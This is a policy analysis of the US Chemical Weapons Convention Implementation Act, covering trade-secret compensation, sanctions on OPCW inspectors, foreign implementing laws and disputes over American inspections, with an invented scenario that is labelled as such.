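The FBI requirement is still law. A September 2026 copy of the U.S. Code's *Authority to conduct inspections* lists no amendment after 2001. Congress loosened the rule once, in October 2000, when it exempted inspections of the plants where the United States destroyed its own chemical weapons, but it has never exempted industrial sites. In 1999, Congress told the State Department to repay the FBI's expenses under the rule on request, up to $2 million over two years.

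The President can also keep a particular inspector out. The Convention lets a state object to individual inspectors, and section 303 requires the President to give "great weight" to a reasonable belief that an inspector has supported terrorism, has committed what would be a felony under American law, or would threaten national security or the country's "economic well-being". The economic ground could cover a chemist who used to work for a foreign competitor. No court can review the President's objection.

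### Suing the United States

Senators were considering compensation well before the Act. In 1994, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* included a section on indemnity for losses.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property. But a firm that sued because an OPCW inspector leaked its trade secrets would ordinarily have a weak case, because the government could reply that the inspector did not work for it and that the leak served no American public purpose. Section 103 removes both defences by treating what inspectors do under the Convention as an act of the United States for a public purpose. The government can't claim sovereign immunity either.

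The firm sues in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. A district court can also hear claims of up to $10,000. The firm must notify the State Department at least a year before it files. During that year the department must pursue any diplomatic or other remedies it considers appropriate, and the time does not count towards any deadline for suing. The wait gives diplomats time to settle the matter, but a competitor can keep using the secret in the meantime.

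In court, the firm must make a prima facie case (enough evidence to win if the other side has no answer) that OPCW staff divulged or took its "proprietary information" without authorisation. The judge considers how valuable and significant the information was, how available it was elsewhere, how far it rested on patents or trade secrets, and whether the technology emerged elsewhere "a reasonable time after the inspection". The last factor helps the firm a great deal, because it can rely on timing even if nobody saw the inspector hand anything over.

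The burden then shifts to the United States to disprove the claim. That could be very difficult, since officials would need to show that an inspector did not disclose the secret, and the alleged disclosure may have happened in another country. Their best hope would be to show that the competitor got the secret another way, such as from a former employee, or had the process before the inspection.

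The burden rule mentions only OPCW officials and inspectors. Section 103 also allows takings claims over the actions of American officials, but a firm that blamed a Commerce employee would struggle to use the rule.

The firm could instead sue in a district court for a tort, a civil wrong such as theft of a trade secret. Section 103 doesn't require a year's notice for a tort suit, but the burden of proof wouldn't shift away from the firm. The firm can also directly sue a foreign competitor for acquiring or using what an inspector wrongfully took.

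### Sanctions, visas and the OPCW's budget

If the United States has to pay for something OPCW staff did, its policy is to recover the money. If an inspector acted on the orders of their home country and that country refuses to reimburse the United States, the Attorney General may sue the country. Section 103 also requires sanctions, which the table lists as they appear in the U.S. Code.

| | Foreign persons and companies | Foreign governments |
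|---|---|---|
| Shortest period | Ten years | Five years |
| Arms | No sales | No sales, export licences or military financing |
| Commercial satellites | No specific rule | No export licences |
| Other controlled exports | Ban | Ban |
| American aid | No specific rule | None, except urgent humanitarian aid |
| Loans from international institutions | United States opposes them | United States opposes them |
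| Export-Import Bank credit | None | None |
| Loans from American banks | None | None |
| Property under US jurisdiction | President blocks transactions | No specific rule |
| Landing rights | None for their aircraft, except in emergencies | None for airlines they own, except in emergencies |
| Presidential waiver | No | Yes, to protect national security |

The sanctions apply to any inspector or other OPCW employee whose conduct made the United States liable, and to foreigners who knowingly helped or encouraged that person to leak. They also apply to a government if the President finds persuasive information that it knowingly helped or encouraged the leak. The United States may suspend the sanctions in either case if it receives full compensation.

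The legal basis for the ban on other controlled exports is now uncertain. The ban relies on two sections of a 1979 export law that Congress repealed in 2018, according to an editorial note to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the inspection rules.

The sanctions on individuals fit badly with the shifted burden of proof. If officials failed to disprove a claim, a court could hold the United States liable without proof that the inspector had leaked anything. The inspector would still face at least ten years of sanctions, which the President could not waive. A careless inspector could face the same penalty, because the rule covers omissions as well as deliberate acts.

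The visa ban on OPCW staff is drafted more carefully, and applies only if the employee leaked wilfully, the leak caused a financial loss, and the United States was found liable. But the ban also covers anyone who "traffics in" the stolen information, the senior officers and controlling shareholders of companies involved in a leak, and the spouses and young children of all these people. A 1996 law on property confiscated by Cuba, which Helms had co-sponsored, contains a very similar list of people to be kept out.

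Condition 16 puts financial pressure on the OPCW to act on leaks. If the President finds persuasive information that an OPCW employee wilfully leaked business information and caused a loss, he must tell Congress within 30 days. He then has 270 days to certify that the Director-General has waived the employee's immunity. If he can't, the United States must withhold half of its annual contribution to the OPCW's regular budget until he certifies either a waiver or a solution that satisfies the injured firm. The second option gives the firm considerable bargaining power. The same penalty applies if a breach involves both a member state and the OPCW, and the commission that the Convention provides for such disputes is not set up in time.

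### A claim over the catalyst

The dates and the $40 million below are invented, but the steps follow the Act and condition 16.

- March 2027: OPCW inspectors visit the flame retardant plant, and one of them learns what the catalyst is.
- June 2028: A foreign competitor starts selling the same product, which contains traces of the same catalyst.
- 1 September 2028: The American firm notifies the State Department, which complains to the Director-General and the competitor's government.
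- 1 October 2028: The President decides that the evidence of a wilful leak is persuasive and tells Congress.
- 28 June 2029: The 270 days run out. The Director-General has not waived the inspector's immunity, so the United States starts withholding half of its contribution.
- 1 September 2029: The firm sues for $40 million.
- Spring 2031: The court finds a prima facie case, because the secret was valuable, nobody else had it and the competitor's product appeared 15 months after the inspection. The government cannot show another source for the secret, so it has to pay.
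- After the judgment: The inspector faces at least ten years of sanctions. The competitor does too if it knowingly encouraged the leak.

The firm gets its money about four years after the inspection, but it doesn't get its secret back.

The step on 1 October is the least likely to happen. Suspicious timing might be enough for a prima facie case, but it is weak evidence that a particular inspector leaked the catalyst on purpose. Unless the President finds that the inspector did so, condition 16 would have no effect. The firm could still win in court, and sanctions on the inspector would still follow.

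### How far these rules limit inspectors

The President's right to reject an inspector is the only rule in this section that directly limits what the OPCW can find out, and it affects who comes rather than what they may see. Section 303 lets the FBI agent watch the inspectors but gives the agent no power to keep them out of a room or file. Section 404 restricts what the American public learns but orders officials to give the OPCW what the Convention requires. Section 103, the visa bans and condition 16 apply only after a suspected leak. The limits on the inspection itself come from the closed records, facility agreements and warrants.

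The penalties could still affect inspections indirectly, because an inspector who risks ten years of sanctions might ask fewer questions or take fewer notes. Condition 16 could do more damage, because the OPCW would have less money for inspections everywhere, including in countries that the United States suspects of cheating. The United States would also fall into arrears. Under Article VIII, a member loses its vote when it owes at least two full years of contributions, a point the United States would reach in about four years if it paid only half its contributions.

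Preparation probably protects a firm's secrets better than any of these penalties. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) concluded in 1993 that verification unavoidably puts some trade secrets at risk, but that firms could reduce the risk by preparing. For instance, the owner of the flame retardant plant could remove the labels from the catalyst drums before the inspectors arrived. Section 310 lets the Defense Department help private sites prepare. This help is free for small businesses and for certain producers that handle no Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals. Other owners have to repay the cost.

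### What the annual reports show

Section 309 requires the President to give Congress a yearly report, in classified and unclassified versions, that should provide evidence of how often secrets leak. The report must name each firm that claims to have lost trade secrets, describe how the loss happened and explain what the government did about it. It must also cover misconduct by inspectors and the number of inspectors the United States barred. The requirement was still in force in 2026, according to the U.S. Code's *Annual report on inspections*.

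None of these reports appears to be public, so the public cannot use them to tell whether inspectors have stolen trade secrets. The U.S. Code requires the President to send them to six congressional committees but does not require anyone to publish them. Even the unclassified versions may contain information that section 404 protects, because the reports have to name firms and describe their losses.

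The U.S. Department of State's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2022) covers whether other countries obey the treaty, not losses at American firms. Court records would not show all of these losses either, because a firm that settled its complaint during the one-year notice period would never have to file a lawsuit.

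## How other countries wrote their laws

Other members also had to reconcile inspectors' access with their own rules on private property. Several gave owners less power to resist inspections than the US Act does. India's law is the closest to the American exemptions, so it is the best test of whether those exemptions spread to other countries.

### Who can let inspectors in

Faiza Patel King, an OPCW official writing in a personal capacity, compared two of these laws in *Implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). Australia's 1994 law appears similar to the American one because it requires OPCW inspectors to have either the occupier's consent or a warrant for both routine and challenge inspections.

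An Australian magistrate applies a much easier test to a challenge inspection than an American judge. The magistrate must be satisfied, on sworn information, that using the inspection powers is "reasonably necessary" to facilitate a challenge inspection under Article IX. Nobody has to show that the firm has probably broken the law. When Australia's own inspectors search for evidence of a crime, they need a separate warrant, which does require reasonable grounds for suspicion. The US Act uses a criminal warrant for both challenge inspections and searches for evidence of a crime.

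France's law of June 1998 requires no warrant for a routine inspection. Officials only have to notify the owner. For a challenge inspection of a private site, they need an order from the president of the local civil court, who must decide immediately. The judge checks that the inspection mandate exists, that the inspectors and escorts were properly appointed, and that the request complies with the Convention.

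King thought courts in both countries might still obstruct inspections. An Australian magistrate could examine whether an inspection was really "in accordance with the Convention", and a French judge could do much the same. If either refused entry, the country would still have to give the OPCW access. King therefore advised governments to set the standard for any warrant as low as possible and to make sure courts could issue one quickly. The American rules for routine inspections fit this advice fairly well, but the probable cause requirement for challenge inspections does not.

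In the United Kingdom, the Secretary of State "may" authorise an inspection under section 25 of the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*. The authorisation describes the area, specifies the type of inspection and names the inspectors. Because the word is "may", a minister who wanted to keep inspectors out could try withholding the authorisation. Britain would then be in breach of the treaty, just as the United States would be if a President used section 307, but the British Act, unlike the American one, does not expressly provide for refusal.

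Section 7 of Ireland's *Chemical Weapons Act, 1997* lets an authorised officer enter a site at any reasonable time, including a site facing a challenge inspection, and requires a warrant only for entry by force.

Japan's law fines an owner who refuses entry to inspectors but provides no warrant to override the refusal, according to *The Challenge Inspection System of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) by Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law at Kyoto University. The lack of a warrant is surprising because Article 35 of Japan's constitution, like the US Fourth Amendment, allows searches on a warrant. A firm with something serious to hide might well prefer to pay the fine. Asada concluded that the Japanese system leaves a greater chance that an inspection won't happen than a warrant system does.

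| Country | Routine inspection of a private plant | Challenge inspection of a private site |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Consent or an administrative warrant | Consent or a criminal warrant, on probable cause |
| Australia | Consent or a warrant, if entry is reasonably necessary for the inspection | The same |
| France | Notice to the owner | A judge's order, mainly after a check of the paperwork |
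| United Kingdom | A minister's authorisation | The same |
| Ireland | Entry at a reasonable time, with a warrant for force | The same |
| Japan | No warrant, but a fine for refusal | The same |
| India | Entry under the statute, and refusal is an offence | The same |

Asada also lists Canada and the United Kingdom among the countries whose laws provide for a warrant if an owner refuses a challenge inspection. In the United Kingdom, however, section 25 leaves the authorisation to a minister.

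### The suspected warehouse again

The differences matter most when a foreign government will not fully explain its suspicion. In the earlier example of the warehouse suspected of holding a sarin ingredient, the accusing state would not name its source and the owner refused entry.

The American judge found too little evidence for a warrant. In Australia, the government could tell the magistrate that the OPCW had ordered an inspection and that the inspectors had to enter the site to carry it out. That should be enough for a warrant, unless the magistrate decided to review the foreign government's reasons. In France, the judge would examine the mandate and the list of names, and the secrecy of the source would matter only if it made the request defective.

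In Japan, the owner could pay the fine and still refuse the inspectors entry. The government would then have to rely on the treaty's clause about constitutional obligations and offer the inspectors another way to resolve the suspicion. Asada thought Japan could invoke that clause because its decision not to use warrants arguably reflects its constitutional system.

The American and Japanese laws could therefore both leave inspectors outside, though only the American one has attracted much criticism. A legislature can weaken a challenge inspection by requiring too much evidence for a warrant or by not providing for a warrant at all.

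### India's law

India's parliament passed its law in August 2000, and most of it took effect in July 2005. It gives firms very little protection against inspectors. Chapter V, which India's national authority (NACWC) publishes as *Inspection, Search, Seizure and Forfeiture*, lets OPCW inspectors interview staff, demand relevant records and take samples. They may photograph an object or building if a question about it remains unresolved. An Indian official accompanies them and sits in on the interviews. Anyone who wilfully refuses an inspector's request without a reasonable excuse commits an offence.

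According to CaseMine's text of the *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000), India's national authority may also order a company that handles scheduled chemicals to close, or have its electricity and water cut off. Indian officials, but not the OPCW, may enter a building by day without a warrant if they have good reason to suspect certain offences, and may break down the door if they meet resistance.

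The state, however, kept two strong protections for itself in NACWC's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000). Section 19(7) forbids sending samples to a laboratory outside India. Section 4 lets the central government deny a request to inspect a "Chemical Weapons Production Facility" if it considers the inspection to be against India's national security or economic interests.

| Point | United States | India |
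|---|---|---|
| Entry without consent | Needs a warrant | Allowed by statute |
| Refusal by the government | Any facility, on national security grounds | Chemical weapons production facilities, on national security or economic grounds |
| Samples sent abroad | Banned | Banned |
| Schedule 3 mixtures that count | 80 percent or more | Threshold of 30 percent |
| Prison for disclosing confidential information | Up to five years | One year to life |

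The first two rows show the biggest difference between the laws. In the United States, both the owner and the President can refuse inspectors. In India, the government can refuse them, but the owner has almost no right to. A firm in India therefore depends on officials to protect its trade secrets.

Section 4 is broader than the American clause in that it covers economic interests, so a government could presumably invoke it to protect a valuable process that has no military use. But it applies to far fewer places. The Indian Act adopts the Convention's definitions for terms it does not define itself, and the Convention defines a "chemical weapons production facility" as a plant designed or used to make chemical weapons, which excludes ordinary chemical works.

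This limit makes the clause awkward to use. To keep inspectors out of the suspected warehouse, India would have to claim the building was a chemical weapons production facility, which is close to what the accuser alleged. The clause would be easier to invoke at a production site India had already declared, but the treaty gives inspectors their clearest right of access there. Section 3 of the Act gives the treaty provisions in its schedule priority over "any other law", but section 4 is part of the same Act, so an Indian court might not let the treaty override it.

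India punishes leaks severely. Section 44, as printed in Lawgist's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act*, sets a prison term of one year to life and a fine of up to 100,000 rupees. NACWC lists the same range for illegally exporting scheduled chemicals. Section 44 covers confidential information that firms give the national authority and what Indian officials learn during an inspection. It does not mention secrets that only an OPCW inspector has learned, and OPCW inspectors have immunity anyway. The penalty therefore applies mainly to India's own officials, who receive far more of a firm's information than the inspectors do.

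### Thresholds that a government can change

A reporting threshold is easier to keep in line with the treaty if officials can change it without a new statute. The French law leaves the quantities to be set by decree. In India, an amendment that took effect in November 2012 made the duty to register "subject to such exemptions and thresholds as may be prescribed", where "prescribed" means set by rules under the Act.

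The American statute sets the limit for Schedule 3 mixtures, so officials could not lower it to match the OPCW's. India's Act also has a section on mixtures, which MyAdvo, an Indian legal website, lists as "Provisions of Convention not to apply to certain mixtures". But the Indian national authority follows the OPCW's limit for Schedule 3.

Firms may prefer a fixed number because officials cannot tighten it without going back to the legislature. But the number can remain in force long after the reason for it has gone.

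### Did the American exemptions spread?

Smithson did not identify the two governments that had told the OPCW's head they would copy the ban on exporting samples. Her source was a New York Times article from May 1998, five months before Congress passed the US Act, so the governments must have been reacting to the Senate's condition or to the bill. India may have been one of them, since it adopted such a ban two years later.

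Tucker was more specific, naming India and Russia. India's statute largely confirms his April 2001 report. Parliament had already passed a ban on exporting samples and a power to refuse some inspections, although neither was yet in force. India did not adopt the third American exemption, the high threshold for mixtures, in the same form. Tucker cited no Russian law or clause, and his claim about Russia remains unconfirmed.

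The other laws in the first table provide little evidence about whether countries copied the United States. The Australian, British, Irish, French and Japanese laws all predate the US Act, and most also predate the Senate's conditions of April 1997. Only India's came later. One case can show that the American clauses could reappear elsewhere, but not that they spread widely.

#### Imitation or a shared motive

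The evidence that India imitated the United States is strongest for the ban on sending samples abroad. India's ban does the same thing as the American one, is also a single sentence with similar wording, and came less than two years later. If India had started from the treaty, it would also have had good reason to avoid such a ban, because the treaty requires two qualified laboratories and India had only one even in 2026.

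The ban may not cover every sample. It applies to samples drawn "by an Inspector or Inspection Team", but under the treaty the plant's own staff normally take them. The OPCW could argue that a sample taken by a plant worker can legally be sent abroad. The Indian government would probably reply that the worker was acting for the inspectors.

India's power to refuse inspections looks less like a copy, because its limit to weapons production facilities and its reference to economic interests have no counterpart in section 307. In May 2000, three months before the Act passed, India objected to making challenge inspections routine and mocked the idea that "entering another's house should be a casual, routine, repetitive activity", as Asada reports. The Act also directs the national authority to counter "frivolous or defamatory" requests against India. With these concerns, India might have wanted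 a right of refusal even if Congress had never written one.

Close American allies also tried to restrict inspectors, independently of any American statute. According to Smithson, Germany, France and Japan pushed for a rule that inspectors must hand over their notebooks at the end of a visit for the host to photocopy. The OPCW's members adopted it in May 1997. That December the organisation's legal adviser concluded that the treaty made the notebooks inviolable, but the Executive Council ignored the advice. Germany and France also argued that inspectors should read a plant's records on site and take no documents away.

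The most likely explanation is that many governments already wanted to protect their secrets, and the American law made it easier for India to do so openly. That would explain why India adopted the sample ban almost unchanged but wrote a different refusal clause.

Even without copying the American law, other governments could cite it against the United States. When the United States accused Iran at a 2003 conference of stockpiling chemical weapons, Iran replied that the United States was itself violating the Convention, including through its implementing law. The accusation against Iran was far more serious than a complaint about a statute, but the law still gave Iran a reply.

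### The same design for nuclear inspections

The United States used much of the chemical model again for nuclear inspections. In 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) discovered that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme in undeclared buildings at a complex where its inspectors were already visiting declared ones. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. Its "complementary access" lets inspectors visit places beyond the usual declared ones to resolve a question about information a state has provided. Asada explains that the IAEA can request this access without a specific suspicion of a violation.

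The United States signed its Additional Protocol in 1998. Congress passed the United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act in December 2006, and the protocol took effect in January 2009.

The rules on consent and administrative warrants closely follow those for routine chemical inspections. Congress again barred staff of the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety agency from taking part in visits to private sites.

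The Act does not provide a separate criminal warrant for access based on suspicion. For some visits the protocol allows two hours' notice or less, which is too little time to find a judge. In those cases the Act lets officials enter without consent or a warrant, as far as the Fourth Amendment permits. Congress made no similar exception for chemical plants, where the treaty's notice periods are much longer.

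Unlike section 307, the security exclusion is in the protocol itself, which excludes access to activities "with direct national security significance" to the United States, and to the places and information associated with those activities. A President who refuses a visit on that ground is therefore using a right the IAEA has accepted, rather than breaking the agreement.

The United States could obtain this exclusion because it is one of the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, and it was volunteering for inspections it did not have to accept. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no member a similar status, so other governments had much less reason to grant the United States an exemption.

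Congress also restricted environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect dust, soil or water and look for traces of nuclear material. Before the IAEA may do this in the United States, the President must determine, and report to Congress, that two main conditions are met:

- The sampling is necessary to improve the IAEA's ability to detect undeclared nuclear activities in a state without nuclear weapons.
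- It will not give the IAEA access to places, activities or information of direct national security significance.

The first condition makes sense because an American nuclear weapons programme is lawful, so the IAEA has no reason to look for one. Sampling in the United States is therefore useful mainly for testing a method or following up a lead about another country.

The chemical law lets inspectors take a sample but requires it to stay in the country. The nuclear law can prevent them from taking one at all, but it is more flexible because the President can allow sampling case by case without asking Congress to change the law.

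### How many members have a law

Many members had no implementing law in the Convention's early years. An OPCW survey from November 2004, which King cites, found that 96 members (58 percent) had passed legislation. Only 53 (32 percent of all members) had laws covering everything the Technical Secretariat considered necessary. Sixteen of the 96 had no penalty for misusing toxic chemicals in general, as opposed to just those on the Convention's schedules.

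These figures are too old to describe the present membership of 193. India's Act, for example, came into force seven months after the survey.

The survey also provides little information about inspections. It covered the bans on chemical weapons, the penalties, their application to citizens abroad, export certificates and failure to declare, but not entry to private property, the power to refuse an inspection or the treatment of samples. A country could therefore have a law that the OPCW counts as complete and still forbid inspectors to send samples abroad.

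## What the US safeguards did to verification

Smithson and Tucker wrote the harshest accounts of the American record in the Convention's first four years. They had good evidence that inspections were being weakened, but the US Act caused little of the damage. American officials caused some of it by being slow and uncooperative, and the OPCW's members caused more by adopting rules that restricted inspectors in every country.

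### Three years without a declaration

According to Levy's *Clinton's Record On Chemical And Biological Arms Control* (1999), a new member had 30 days to declare its chemical industry. The United States took about three years. The Commerce Department announced the declaration on 8 May 2000, although *Chemical and biological weapon*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, dates it to April. Until then, American chemical companies had no routine inspections.

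| Stage | End of stage | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Congress passes the US Act | 21 October 1998 | 18 months |
| The White House divides the work among agencies | 25 June 1999 | 8 months |
| The Commerce Department writes its regulations | 30 December 1999 | 6 months |
| Firms report, and the government compiles the declaration | Early May 2000 | 4 months |

The exemptions do not seem to have caused delay. A law without them would have had to go through the same stages, and Congress does not appear to have spent 18 months arguing about them. The Senate passed its bill within a month of approving the treaty, and Smithson notes that the House drafted almost identical exemptions. In June 1998 Clinton vetoed a bill that contained the House text, because Congress had attached it to sanctions over Iran's missile programme.

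Smithson blamed the wait for a statute on neglect and political games between Congress and the White House. Agencies then quarrelled for months over who would be in charge. Levy called the remaining delay a "bureaucratic logjam" and said industry was not resisting. The three-year delay therefore had very little to do with the law's content.

### What European governments refused

While American plants were unavailable, inspectors visited plants in other countries. By 29 April 1999, other members had declared 315 Schedule 2 sites and 392 Schedule 3 sites, according to Kelle's *Problems and Prospects of CWC Implementation After the Fourth Session* (1999). The European Union complained that its members had received 64 percent of Schedule 2 inspections and 54 percent of Schedule 3 inspections in 1998. The OPCW had planned to inspect American plants in 1999, and when it moved some of those inspections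 to other countries, their governments resented it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*.

Tucker wrote that the European states "finally rebelled" in 1999 and refused further inspections until the United States complied. Other accounts are milder. Smithson reported in mid-1999 that Italy, China, France and Germany had threatened to stop inspections. According to Kelle, the OPCW's members reached a compromise that summer in their budget for 2000. It set aside 50 first visits to Schedule 2 sites for the United States and allowed only 10 repeat visits in countries that had already declared their Schedule 2 sites. If the American declaration came too late, the OPCW would use the spare inspections at less sensitive plants in countries that had received no Schedule 2 inspections in 1998 or 1999.

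The inspection totals fit this milder version. They come from Kelle's 1999 article and from Kelle (2000), in *The CWC at Three*.

| Inspections | April 1997 to April 1999 | May 1999 to April 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 sites | 93 | 23 |
| Schedule 3 sites | 15 | 43 |

Schedule 2 inspections fell to about half their earlier yearly rate, while Schedule 3 inspections rose sharply. The totals do not show which countries the inspectors visited, so some European governments may have refused inspections entirely for a time. But industrial inspections overall clearly continued.

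The delay still wasted inspectors' time. In June 1999 the Director-General expected only "a token rate" of industrial inspections for the rest of the year, although his staff could have handled two or three a week. The delay also made it awkward for the United States to criticise others. Iran was among the countries that had also missed the deadline, and Tucker thought it was happy to use the American delay as an excuse.

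### How officials treated inspectors at American plants

The Commerce Department set its own limits before the first inspection. It told the OPCW that it lacked the money and staff to host as many visits as the OPCW wanted. It would receive only one team at a time, with at least a week between inspections, which it said would protect business information.

The week's gap between inspections ruled out sequential inspections, in which a team visits several plants on one trip. Levy credited these trips with helping to keep the OPCW's costs lower than expected. The US Act required none of these limits, though its requirement that an FBI agent accompany every team may have made visits harder to staff.

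The more serious dispute was about what inspectors could see once they arrived. According to Tucker, American officials drew the boundary of a plant site narrowly and restricted access so much that inspectors could not verify the absence of banned chemicals. The officials agreed that verifying this was a proper aim, but said it did not entitle inspectors to enter every part of a site, or undeclared plants next to the declared one, unless they first identified an "ambiguity", meaning a specific doubt about compliance.

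Suppose a company declares a phosgene plant and has another production building 100 metres away. Inspectors find that the phosgene records match the declaration, then ask to see the second building in case somebody is making a nerve agent there. On the American view, they first need a reason to doubt the company, such as an unexplained delivery. A company that kept its secret production separate from its phosgene business would give them no such reason.

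The Verification Annex partly supports the American position. At a Schedule 3 site, it makes the declared plant the focus of the inspection and lets inspectors request access to other parts of the site to clear up ambiguities. But inspectors must also check for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, which is hard to do from inside one building. The dispute was about what the Convention meant, so American officials could have taken the same position even if Congress had passed no exemptions.

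Tucker reports that the inspected firms were generally willing to compromise, but the government, particularly the Commerce Department, was not. The OPCW responded by inspecting the same sites again, so firms had to host extra visits because of a restriction they had not insisted on.

### Disputes at weapons depots

American officials were also strict at the Army's chemical weapons depots, where OPCW inspections began in June 1997. Smithson describes an early visit when inspectors brought the wrong electrical adapter. Their hosts refused to lend them one or let them buy one at a nearby shop, because it would not have been approved equipment.

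The disputes over tagging and weighing mattered more. Inspectors put tamper-proof tags on some munitions to mark them for sampling or to track them until the Army destroyed them. Because sampling is slow and expensive, the United States wanted as few tags as possible and proposed two for each storage building. The two sides settled on three for a building with one type of chemical agent. American officials then insisted on three even for buildings with two types, although Smithson thought at least six were necessary. With fewer tags, inspectors had to rely more on the markings painted on the shells, which a cheating state could easily change.

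Inspectors also wanted to weigh the large steel containers the Army used to store chemical agent in bulk. American officials refused on safety grounds. Smithson found this unconvincing, because the containers were modified commercial ones of a kind that industry often weighs. Officials admitted privately that the containers were not all equally full, so weighing them would have shown that the US declaration was inaccurate. The inspectors had to estimate the contents with ultrasound instead. A state that wanted to keep some of its nerve agent could defeat that method by replacing the agent it removed with water.

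Russia and South Korea, which also had chemical weapons to destroy, repeated the American arguments against tagging and sampling almost word for word. India objected to weighing equipment. As a member of the Executive Council, it had seen the American facility agreement, which let inspectors weigh boxes of munitions but not the bulk containers. Smithson admitted that India could have learned of the American position in some other way.

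The US Act can't have caused the early disputes, because Congress passed it more than a year after the first inspections. These cases suggest that governments were quick to copy American officials' behavior when it suited them, though they didn't copy everything. Smithson reports that Russia was generally welcoming, and that its officials volunteered extra documents and helped inspectors repair equipment.

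Smithson relied heavily on anonymous interviews for this account, which makes it hard to check. She also recorded that both sides admitted mistakes, that the disputes became less frequent and that the United States later lent inspectors some equipment. Even so, by mid-1999 inspectors had consistently given the United States the lowest of their three grades for cooperation. (The lowest grade was "good".)

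### Rules that restricted inspectors everywhere

Germany, France and Japan, not the United States, pushed for the rule on copying inspectors' notebooks. The rule predates the US Act by 17 months. By 1999 almost every country was asking for copies. By 2001, according to Tucker, the rule also covered laptops, cameras and video recorders.

Smithson expected inspectors to stop writing down their suspicions. A government can bar an inspector without giving a reason, and an inspector barred by several governments would have little work outside The Hague. Inspectors who relied on memory could easily be accused of getting details wrong. She proposed recording ordinary plant data on worksheets that the host could copy, and keeping the notebooks private. This would have protected most trade secrets about as well as the rule did, since an inspector can remember a secret without writing it down. Her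 argument is persuasive, but she gave no example of an inspector who had left something out of their notes.

The members also let a host government keep any recording device that its officials said still held information unrelated to the treaty. Tucker criticised the United States for failing to stop these changes, but many other governments also accepted them.

Restrictions on testing equipment may have been more damaging than the American ban on sending samples abroad. In *The first CWC Review Conference* (2002), a collection from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Daniel Feakes wrote that the OPCW's sampling equipment could detect only whether scheduled chemicals were present. Inspectors could miss a new nerve agent not on the schedules, and might never realise that they had found an unknown compound worth sending to a laboratory. In that case, the ban would make no difference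 because they would not try to send a sample.

Members also kept the OPCW short of money. In 2001 about two thirds of them had not paid their regular contributions, and the United States owed nearly $1.7 million for inspections on its own territory. According to Tucker, the Director-General warned that industrial inspections might fall from 140 a year to 25. That cut would have been far larger than the total number of inspections that American plants received in a year. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2002), an audit for Congress, also blamed poor planning at the OPCW and expected budget shortfalls to keep affecting inspections unless the planning improved.

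### The critics and the defenders

Smithson called the United States "the malignancy in the midst of the CWC". She cited its late declaration, its unpaid bills, its failure to supply promised equipment, its officials' conduct, and the exemptions. On the exemptions, she wrote mostly about what would happen if other countries copied them.

Tucker went further, calling the exemptions "serious impediments to effective implementation of the CWC". He argued that they violated the spirit of a treaty meant to treat all members alike, and that they set a bad example. Both points are fair, but neither shows that an exemption stopped an inspector from finding something out. He cited the disputes over plant boundaries as examples of actual obstruction.

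Defenders of the American record can point to industry's cooperation, which the Commerce Department praised in *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month* (2000), a press release from what is now its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The department had an interest in saying so, but Levy and Tucker, who both criticised the government, agreed that companies were not the problem.

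They can also point to hundreds of completed inspections, but about two thirds of the 698 that the OPCW had carried out or begun worldwide by 1 May 2000 were at chemical weapons sites. The numbers for American industry are much smaller. Steve Goldman, a Commerce official, said in a 2002 speech that his office had hosted 35 inspections since May 2000 and processed more than 700 declarations a year. By February 2006 the total number of inspections was 67, according to BIS.

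That is about 12 a year, so on average the legal limit of 20 a year for Schedule 3 and other organic chemical sites did not limit the number of inspections. The rate fell from roughly 15 a year at first to about 9, possibly because the OPCW had finished its overdue first visits. These figures show that American plants regularly admitted inspectors. Tucker's complaint was about how much the inspectors saw, which the figures do not measure.

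The remaining defence of the safeguards is that nobody has invoked the most controversial clauses. This defence is stronger for the President's power to refuse an inspection than for the 80 percent limit on Schedule 3 mixtures, which doesn't need to be invoked because firms apply it every year when they decide what to report.

### What changed after 2001

Smithson had worried that the American example would encourage other members to delay their declarations, and in November 1999 nearly a quarter of members had still not submitted them. But by mid-May 2000 the OPCW had received all the overdue initial declarations, which Kelle credited mostly to the Technical Secretariat's hard work. He also expected the gap between the number of inspections in the United States and elsewhere to close by about the end of 2001.

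The Convention survived the trends that Tucker warned in 2001 could "fatally undermine" it. In *Controlling Chemical Weapons in the New International Order*, a 2022 paper from the US National Defense University, Caves and Carus record that the OPCW carried out thousands of routine inspections in its first 15 years and took most important decisions by consensus. That consensus broke down after Syria joined in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. Russia, supported by China and Iran, protected Syria from the consequences. Caves and Carus trace the OPCW's present difficulties to this conflict, which has little to do with how the United States inspects its chemical plants.

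Tucker's emphasis had changed by 2010. In *The Future of Chemical Weapons*, Tucker (2010) wrote that effective implementation of the Convention had reduced the number of countries with chemical weapons from nearly 20 in the 1980s to about six. He still saw major gaps in the inspection of industry, but the first one he described came from the treaty itself. Routine inspections depend on the three schedules, which members had never updated, so a plant that made a newer nerve agent might not have to admit inspectors. After the attempted murder of a former Russian agent in England in 2018, members closed part of this gap by adding Novichok agents to the schedules.

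In 2000 Kelle assumed that members had delayed the 30 percent limit on mixtures until 2002 to give the United States time to change its law, but Congress never changed it.

### The effect of each clause

Little information is public, particularly on refusals and warrants, so "none documented" in the table below does not prove that a clause had no effect.

| Clause of the US Act | What it narrowed on paper | Has it been used? | Documented effect |
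|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on making contracts depend on a waiver of rights (102, 308) | The government cannot secure consent in advance through its contracts | Applies automatically | None documented |
| Claims and sanctions over leaks (103) | Nothing directly, though inspectors might become more cautious | No known case | None documented |
| Facility agreements (302) | Areas and records can be closed in advance | An agreement covered weapons depots by 1999 | Inspectors could not weigh bulk containers, but this reflected the government's position, not a rule in the Act |
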